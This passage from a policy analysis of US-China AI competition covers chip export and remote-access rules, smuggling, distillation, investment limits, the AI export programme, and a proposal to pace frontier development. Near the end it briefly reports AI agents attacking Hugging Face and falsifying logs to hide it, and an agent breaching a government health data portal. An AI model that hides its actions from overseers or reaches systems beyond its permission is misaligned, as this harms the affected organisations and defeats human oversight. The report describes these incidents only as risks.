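This threshold is low. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much in a year without a licence, and 758 chips is about 3% of the number used to train GPT-4, although those were older and slower. BIS adds together data centres that share their work over a network, so a company cannot train a large model by linking several small sites. Ten unconnected centres with 700 H100s each would stay below the limit, but they would be of little use for training, though quite useful for serving customers.

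Suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre operator will not or cannot identify them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use. The rule also applies after chips are delivered, so an operator that starts serving Chinese companies with chips it already owns may need a licence, as National Law Review explains. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

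A second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because BIS thinks buyers there are especially likely to pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month. A third part makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. ChinaTalk reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause some shipments to Chinese companies, including phone makers.

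Chinese companies can get round the rule in several ways. It does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. The operator of the two largest Malaysian sites that ChinaTalk identifies gets 69% of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance. ByteDance owns TikTok, so it has an unusually strong case for the exemption, and officials would find it hard to check whether it was also using the chips for other purposes.

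The legal basis for the rule is also uncertain. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress has not passed the bill, so it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule.

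BIS now also says that its 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a foreign data centre's compute. Operators that believed they were acting legally may therefore have broken the law for three years, and BIS wants them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about the past "contestable".

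The licence requirement for new shipments looks the most legally secure, since physical chips cross a border and BIS has long controlled goods according to their use. The 90-day requirement for existing operators is legally weaker, because WilmerHale could not identify the prohibition that those licences would lift. Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing the bill.

### Smuggling and Megaspeed

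According to Institute for Progress figures in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, nearly a quarter of China's compute is rented and another fifth comes from smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

Part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server sent through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The statistics also include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. The prices are more suspicious,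 because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is what AI servers cost. Nanos and colleagues sell supply-chain data to investors, but anyone can check the customs figures.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. The case may involve both renting and smuggling. Before November, Megaspeed could probably have rented chips to Chinese customers with little legal risk, but it could not lawfully have sent them to China.

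The case also raises doubts about enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department also delayed for months before putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. It added Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November.

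On 17 November the chair of Nvidia's board said the company did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). About a week later Nvidia brought him back under pressure from Trump. Huang had been the leading advocate of selling chips to China and had said there was no evidence of smuggling, so his return makes strict enforcement look less certain. But Nvidia has become more careful, and at the end of November it announced technology to track its chips. This should make new chips harder to smuggle but will not recover those already in China.

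### Denial and dependence

One of two competing theories about export controls, the denial theory, holds that a scarcity of chips slows China. Miller argues in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that the 2022 controls helped American companies buy the world's best chips while Chinese companies could not, and that this is an important reason why the United States leads. On this view, each chip sold to a Chinese laboratory helps a rival, and the harm is greatest while AI is speeding up AI research.

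The dependence theory, which Huang supports, is that China is easier to influence as a customer. Chinese engineers who write software for Nvidia chips would find it hard to switch. Sales also take revenue away from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, and help fund Nvidia's next design. A ban guarantees Huawei a home market, however poor its chips are at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, made a similar argument when he defended the H200 sales as good for American technology.

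The revenue argument is weak at present. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, but Nvidia's interim chief executive said total revenue would not be affected because other customers were waiting for the chips. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, it does not need Chinese sales to fund its research. The argument could become stronger if demand for AI chips fell.

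The United States has more leverage over China when Chinese companies rent chips than when they buy them, because it can cut off access to rented chips but cannot take back chips already sold. It is now trying to cut off that access, and the threat works only because Chinese companies came to rely on renting. Miller notes that some supporters of the dependence theory predicted this. But a threat loses its force once a government carries it out, and Chinese companies will be reluctant to rely on rented American chips again.

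### The compute gap to 2030

How far the United States can widen the gap depends largely on Huawei. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. They expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but not to catch up.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, on assumptions that favour Huawei. It forecasts that Huawei's output will rise from 800,000 chips in 2025 to four million in 2027, but that the total computing power of those chips will fall from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's because Nvidia will grow even faster. The main obstacles are in manufacturing. China's leading chip foundry cannot get the best chipmaking tools, and only a fifth of the advanced memory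 made by the Chinese company CXMT is usable, Hindustan Times reports.

Rhodium Group compared two US policies by estimating the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms under each. Under a transactional policy, Chinese companies would rent chips through large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, the United States would stop smuggling and most remote access and withdraw the H200 licences.

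| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium estimates that the 2027 gap in the second scenario would be sixfold without strict enforcement, so enforcement would double it. A doubling is plausible. If rented and smuggled chips provide about 45% of China's compute, removing them all would leave 55% and widen a sixfold gap to about elevenfold (6 / 0.55). Withdrawing the H200s would widen it a little more.

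The table can also be used to test the claim that controls backfire. If strict enforcement caused Chinese production to grow quickly and a transactional policy kept it slow, the gap in the United States' favour would be five times in 2030 under either policy, but much larger in 2027 under strict enforcement. If US policy made no difference to Chinese production, strict enforcement would leave a larger gap in both years. Supporters of the dependence theory therefore have to rely on what happens after 2030, when US controls could no longer constrain a China with a large chip industry, or on benefits other than compute.

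These are one firm's projections, and other estimates use different measures. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if all exports and smuggling stopped. It counted only chips added that year, whereas Rhodium counted all chips in place. By the institute's estimate, the ratio would fall below four if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a chip based on its newer Blackwell design.

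A 12-fold compute gap also does not mean that American models would be 12 times better. ChinaTalk estimates that for every ten percentage points of rented compute the November rule stops, China's frontier compute would reach a given level a little over a month later by the end of 2028. Stopping half would cause a delay of more than five months. The delay in models would be shorter, because Chinese laboratories can learn from American ones.

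Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled course between the two policies, because Trump fears Chinese retaliation and his advisers disagree. China's Commerce Ministry has promised countermeasures to the November rule but has not said what they will be.

### Distillation as a way round the chip limits

Distillation lets a laboratory benefit from chips it does not control, because it trains its model on answers that an American company's chips produce. The laboratory still needs its own chips to train the model and run it for customers. Distillation therefore saves computing power mainly in research, and chip limits still restrict how widely the laboratory can offer the model.

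US companies have accused Chinese laboratories of doing this since January 2025, when OpenAI said it had evidence against DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. China's government rejects the accusations.

Anthropic can see the questions its customers send, so its count of suspicious exchanges is probably reliable, but outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to particular companies. How much the Chinese models gained from distillation is also unclear. Laboratories commonly distil their own models, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

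American laboratories tightened their defences against distillation in 2026. A company can check customers' identities, look for groups of accounts that send similar questions in bulk, and hide a model's reasoning. Honest customers also face the identity checks and lose access to reasoning they may want to see. None of these measures can stop distillation completely while the public can use the models, because a customer in another country can collect answers and pass them on.

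Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that in November Washington and the laboratories acted against smuggling, renting and distillation at the same time. That matters because closing one route makes the others more valuable. ChinaTalk expects a shortage of rented chips could lead to more attempts to steal model weights, so tighter chip controls increase the need for security at American laboratories.

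### What each theory predicts

| Question | Denial predicts | Dependence predicts | Observed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do Chinese laboratories do when supply tightens? | Train and release more slowly | Switch to Chinese chips | Tencent expects delays, and Alibaba is turning to its own chips |
| What happens when the United States offers good chips? | China buys them and speeds up | China buys them and puts off its own | China's government kept most H200s out |
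| Does Chinese chipmaking grow? | Yes, but too slowly to matter | Yes, because of the controls | Its market share is rising, but its total output is small |
| Does China fall further behind in models? | Yes | Not for long | No clear change yet |

The evidence on the first question is recent and comes mostly from company executives. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow and updates will come later. Alibaba's Eddie Wu expects his company's shortage of computing power to worsen over the next two years. Both companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have smaller reserves and have to keep releasing models to attract investors.

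China's decision to protect its own chip industry from the H200 is a problem for both theories, but a bigger one for the dependence theory. Its supporters can answer that after four years of bans Chinese leaders no longer trusted American supplies, and that an earlier offer might have worked. This is possible, but China's government was already worried about its lack of high-end chips in 2017, long before the bans. Controls probably sped up a policy China would have followed anyway.

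Chinese chipmakers' market share overstates their progress. Hindustan Times cites a UBS forecast that they could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. If they made 40 of every 100 chips sold and foreign supplies fell from 60 to about four, their share would reach 90% without any increase in their output. The theories differ on total output, where Huawei remains far behind.

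The fourth question matters most, and measurements of the model gap do not yet answer it. After four years of controls, Chinese laboratories are still only months behind, which seems to count against denial. Its supporters reply that the controls leaked, and they have some evidence. An analysis cited by ChinaTalk found signs that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the laboratories could only have rented or smuggled. Blaming every disappointment on leaks would make the case for denial untestable, but the November rule offers a fairly good test if the Commerce Department enforces it. If most renting and smuggling has stopped and Chinese models are still about as close by the end of 2027, chips matter less than Sullivan and his successors believed.

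## Investment limits and the promotion of AI abroad

Chip controls do not stop American venture funds from financing Chinese laboratories, nor do they stop foreign companies, such as a bank in Brazil, from running their customer service on Chinese models. The US government uses investment rules to restrict this financing, and it helps American companies sell AI abroad to try to keep foreign companies from using Chinese models. China's government now uses similar methods.

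### American money in Chinese AI

Since 2 January 2025 the Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, under an order that President Biden signed in 2023. Part of the concern is that American investment often comes with managerial help and "access to investment and talent networks", according to a Treasury official quoted in Capacity Media's *US Treasury Department restricts US investments in Chinese AI, chips*.

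Investors have to work out for themselves whether these deals are banned, reportable or unrestricted. The Treasury does not review them one by one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Investors may go ahead with a reportable deal but must notify the Treasury after closing it. If they make a banned one, the Treasury can fine them and force them to sell. The Treasury secretary can exempt a deal in the national interest.

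In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law for seven years through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The law adds five countries, including Russia and Iran, and technologies such as hypersonic systems. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a much stricter rule on AI to implement the law. The current computing thresholds in the table come from Mondaq's *At Long Last, Final Rule For Outbound Investment Regulations Published*, and the proposed terms come from Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026).

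| AI investments | Rule in force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | The company's AI is for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or took more than 10^25 operations to train (10^24 if the data are mainly biological) | The company develops any AI system, including products built on another company's model |
| Reportable | Certain other uses, or more than 10^23 operations | None |
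| Unrestricted | Smaller systems for civilian use | Companies that only use off-the-shelf AI internally |
| Main exceptions | Publicly traded shares, and passive stakes of up to $2 million in a fund | Largely the same |

The Treasury's reason for dropping the thresholds is that no single measure can now distinguish advanced models. DeepSeek illustrates the problem. Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters it uses at a time and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, the model on which it built R1, used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

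6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

That is a third of the threshold for a ban. An American fund could therefore have bought a stake in the developer of one of the world's best models and only had to report it, provided the model was not intended for a banned use.

The rules also leave a gap for companies that build on other people's models. In April 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, a company with Chinese founders. Manus's AI agents ran on models from Anthropic and others, and Benchmark's lawyers reportedly concluded that the rules did not apply because Manus had not developed its own model. Under the proposal, adding agent abilities to someone else's model would count as development.

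The proposed ban would also cover many businesses that have little to do with national security. Holland & Knight expect it to reach most companies in China with an AI product, which could include a maker of warehouse robots or the operator of a shopping app with a chatbot. The Treasury is accepting comments until 7 December. The law calls for a final rule by 13 March 2027, according to K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026).

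### Chinese money in the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews individual foreign investments in the country. It can require changes, such as keeping customers' data away from a foreign owner, but only the president can block a deal. Trump did so in 2017, when a fund with Chinese state backing tried to buy the chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor. A 2018 law extended the committee's powers to some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

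In February 2026 the Treasury asked for comments on a "Known Investor Program" to simplify CFIUS reviews of foreign investment. The program aims to attract more money from allies and partners, according to the department's *Treasury Issues Request for Information on CFIUS Known Investor Program*. Faster reviews would suit the Gulf states, which want American chips and have a lot of money to invest.

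### The American AI export programme

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages with five layers: chips and servers, data systems, models, security, and applications for particular industries. The department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. Foreign companies can join a group unless they are Chinese.

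By July 2026 the department had received 78 applications, three times as many as it expected, and officials worried that they had too few staff to handle them, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026). The department named the first 33 groups on 16 November. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that US commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The sellers get faster export licensing and priority referrals for federal financing. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

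In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 groups, says that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If the company wins a contract in another country, it will be hard to tell whether it would have done so without the programme.

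### Pax Silica and the Gulf chip deals

Pax Silica is a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from critical minerals to chip factories and data centres. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and the first countries to sign its declaration included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. The declaration is a statement of shared aims, not a treaty.

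Membership does not bring unrestricted access to American technology. The November chip rule singled out five countries, including Singapore, because buyers there might pass chips on. Allies also lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, when the US government barred foreigners from using them. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, defended those curbs as brief and meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). That may be true, but allies now know that they can suddenly lose access to an American model.

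The United States has approved large exports of chips to the Gulf states. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. A year later it agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). A third are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the rest are for US-operated data centres in Qatar. The full 300,000 would be 12 times the number of chips used to train GPT-4, and today's chips are much faster.

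The Qatar deal has conditions on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and enforcing them will take close attention. If all the chips were Nvidia B300s, a data centre would reach the threshold in the November rule by letting Chinese companies use 223 of them, fewer than one in a thousand.

### Selling widely and selling selectively

A US government that wants supremacy has good reasons to sell AI to as many countries as possible, since sales strengthen American companies at the expense of Chinese ones. But it also has good reasons to be selective, because chips sold abroad may end up serving Chinese companies and a Gulf state with a huge AI industry might later follow its own interests. The Commerce Department pursued both aims on 16 November, when, as ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* notes, it named its export groups and tightened its chip rules.

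In 2024, Carchidi and Soliman saw the same tension in Microsoft's partnership with G42. US officials wanted to use business ties to draw the UAE away from Chinese technology, but they also wanted to control what crossed its borders, and the partners scaled back their initial ambitions.

The decision to sell should depend on what the customer would do if the United States refused. Chinese companies such as Huawei are expanding aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*. But Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, and Chinese laboratories are short of chips themselves. Qatar could not have bought the equivalent of its 300,000 chips from China, though it could have quickly downloaded Chinese models. The argument for selling widely is therefore much stronger for models and applications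 than for chips, at least until Huawei can make far more of them.

### China's countermeasures

China's government has also started to control who can acquire its AI companies and their technology. The AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and in December of that year Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials investigated the sale and in 2026 ordered the companies to unwind it. After the order, other Chinese founders could not assume that moving abroad would free them to sell to an American buyer. Like the US limits on investment, the order also discourages American funds from backing Chinese start-ups, because funds usually make their money when a company is sold or lists its shares.

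China has also proposed export controls on AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data, Gulf News reports. On 4 December a foreign ministry spokesman criticised US controls as a "technological iron curtain". The Chinese proposal is hard to reconcile with the country's practice of publishing models, since an export licence has little effect once anyone can download the weights.

Chinese laboratories have won a large following by publishing their models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a loop in which low prices attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, more than for any other model family. In 2025 Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as a base for one such derivative,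 its Southeast Asian language model, shortly before the country signed the Pax Silica declaration.

### Chinese models in American companies

American companies use Chinese models too. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses Qwen in customer support, and its chief executive called the model "fast and cheap" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

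In August 2026, 60% of the American tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, adds that US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The open-weight models' share of spending is therefore much smaller: about 5% if US models cost 30 times as much (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 30)), and about 13% if they cost ten times as much. OpenRouter's data leave out companies that run the models on their own computers.

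The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committee fears that companies will come to depend on Chinese developers, who could then raise their prices. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and China's government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's best models.

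The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. If Moonshot stopped publishing models, Cursor could keep using the copy it has. The committee estimates that replacing a model can take months, whereas replacing the telecoms equipment took years. Hidden behaviour is a harder problem, because a company can modify and rename a Chinese model and sell it inside another product without disclosing its origin. Uren finds the committee "a bit handwavy" about the specific dangers, and notes that DoorDash already treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

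Chinese laboratories in turn depend on the United States for chips and for models to distil. The committee found that American companies also help to supply the laboratories' training data. Each side could slow the other's next models more easily than it could disable the ones already in use.

The chairs want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also propose a national effort to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training. This is the more promising idea, because companies chose the Chinese models for their price and flexibility and will need replacements. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor has told the committees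 it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

### Effects on money and on allies

Nobody has measured how much the American rules have reduced investment in Chinese AI. The Treasury received about 100 notifications between January 2025 and the autumn of 2026, according to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026), but that figure excludes deals that investors abandoned. The first penalty was $200,000, for failing to report an investment of about $92,000. In January 2026 Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) predicted that the new law would not greatly affect investment flows, but the Treasury later proposed its broad ban.

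American investors used to be a significant source of money for Chinese AI companies. CSET found that they took part in 17% of deals from 2015 to 2021. Chinese companies now have other sources. A Chinese hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early models, and the House committee reports that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers to sustain heavy losses. Z.ai and MiniMax each raised more than half a billion dollars by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. The outbound rules make an exception for publicly traded shares, so Americans can generally buy shares in both companies on the exchange. The ban would therefore hurt young companies that need an experienced backer more than the established laboratories that worry US officials most.

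Allies have not chosen one side. The Gulf states have accepted American security conditions in return for chips, which shows that scarce hardware gives the United States influence. Singapore's choice of Qwen suggests that this influence does not extend to models that anyone can download. It is too early to judge the export programme by its sales because the first packages have been on offer for less than a month.

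An investor who favoured supremacy would avoid all Chinese AI, including the listed shares that the Treasury still allows, and might fund an American open-weight laboratory instead. A policy of parity would allow investment in Chinese hospital software or factory robots but not in military, surveillance or hacking tools. This is closer to the current rule than to the proposal. The weakness of this approach is that a model good enough to run a hospital may also be useful to an army. A supporter of a limited lead would probably keep a ban on investing in the most capable laboratories and look for a better test than training compute.

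Under US supremacy, an ally would buy the whole American package and keep Chinese suppliers out, in exchange for early access to the best chips and models. Under parity, it would buy from both countries and keep open-weight models on its own computers, so that neither government could switch off its public services. This would cost more to run and secure, and the US may trust the ally less. After the access curbs of June 2026, even a close ally has reason to pay for some of this protection.

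## Talks with China and proposals to slow down

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious accidents, but neither has agreed to limit what its laboratories build. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development, eventually with China's cooperation. Both governments rejected the idea that month.

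### What the two governments have agreed

According to Brookings, the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, were mismatched because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* reports that both governments published this commitment. It is a statement of principle with no provision for inspections.

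After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would begin a dialogue, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

At the Washington summit in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two measures, so both governments are on record. CBS News reported that China's foreign ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

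In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were setting up the channel. He also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The two sides described the Shenzhen meeting later that month differently. Bessent's version included the agreement on human involvement in major military operations. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but mentions no agreement on military AI. China promised more cooperation on AI in its official summary, and the United States had not yet published its own summary a day after the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to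 contain chip row*. The military agreement therefore looks much less firm than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

The incident channel also needs a lot of work before it can be useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and find technical staff to run the channel. China already requires companies to report incidents, but the United States is still considering whether to do so.

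Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that the channel should cover accidents such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Such an accident has become plausible. Nearly 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that AI had begun to advance much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He did not want companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each one safe, and thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

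1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same continuous access as an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, examine how it trains its models and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors may be illegal.
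3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with evaluators. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

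In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier AI development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still thought a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable, and he wanted Washington to negotiate with China without loosening US export controls.

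### How much delay a lead allows

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, because Chinese laboratories that kept their pace would otherwise overtake them. Let *L* be the US lead in months, *D* the total delay that US laboratories accept, and *R* the delay on the Chinese side over the same period. The United States stays level or ahead as long as

D ≤ L + R.

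The table assumes that US laboratories start with a six-month lead. If China keeps its pace (R = 0), they can delay by a total of six months without falling behind, either by stopping for six months or by working more slowly over a longer period. If Chinese laboratories slow down too, US laboratories can delay for longer.

| US pace | Chinese pace | Months until China draws level | Total US delay by then, in months |
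|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 6 | 6 |
| Half | Full | 12 | 6 |
| Three-quarters | Full | 24 | 6 |
| Half | Three-quarters | 24 | 12 |
| Half | Half | Never | No limit |

A six-month lead is too short for Amodei's proposal. Chinese laboratories would have to fall at least six months further behind for the United States to gain one year, and 18 months further behind for it to gain two. Amodei writes that the three steps need not happen strictly in order, but on current measurements the democracies could not gain even one year unless their lead grew or China slowed down.

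The size of the lead is also uncertain. A government that wanted to be sure of staying ahead would plan for the lowest public measurement, about two months, which would leave very little time for a slowdown.

China might slow down without agreeing to. mtslive's *America First* suggests that a slower pace in the United States would also slow open models elsewhere, since their developers learn from American ones, but admits that this is speculation. If every month of US delay cost Chinese laboratories *k* months, the longest delay the United States could afford would be

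D = L / (1 − k).

With a six-month lead and *k* at one half, the limit is 12 months. This is a problem for Amodei, who also wants to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling US models. That would probably increase the lead but make China's pace depend less on America's. If the lead rose to nine months and *k* fell to a quarter, the United States would still be limited to 12 months.

mtslive also suggests that US companies could slow their releases while continuing to advance internally. That would protect the lead but not against the danger that worries Amodei most, because at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

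### Responses to the plan

Trump opposed slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). On the day of his September talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail (KIOS, *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions*, 2026). He sounded more favourable in Shenzhen, where he said that he and Xi both thought guardrails for AI were good (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026), but he has not proposed any limit on the speed of development.

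A Chinese government spokesperson called Amodei's proposal unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, KIOS reports. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. China has some grounds for this complaint, because Amodei also supports restricting its access to chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chinese leaders would be negotiating a slowdown with a country that was trying to hold back their progress with or without an agreement.

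Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the proposal, and that OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Outside the industry, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting AI companies regulate themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help it keep its lead. Amodei's November proposal partly answers this objection, because a law would give the government power over Anthropic as well as its competitors.

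In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he doubts that a slightly better model would bring military domination, and he asks why Amodei assumes that people would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances unimportant. If he is right about the military value of a small lead, losing it for a while would be less dangerous than Amodei thinks, and the United States could accept a slowdown longer than its lead.

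### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down AI development. None had a clear answer, though several had told her that stricter export controls would make them more comfortable with limiting its pace. Amodei writes in his own essay that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

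She thinks the obstacle is mainly psychological. Chinese models have trailed American ones throughout the past year, yet Americans keep finding other reasons to believe that China is about to win:

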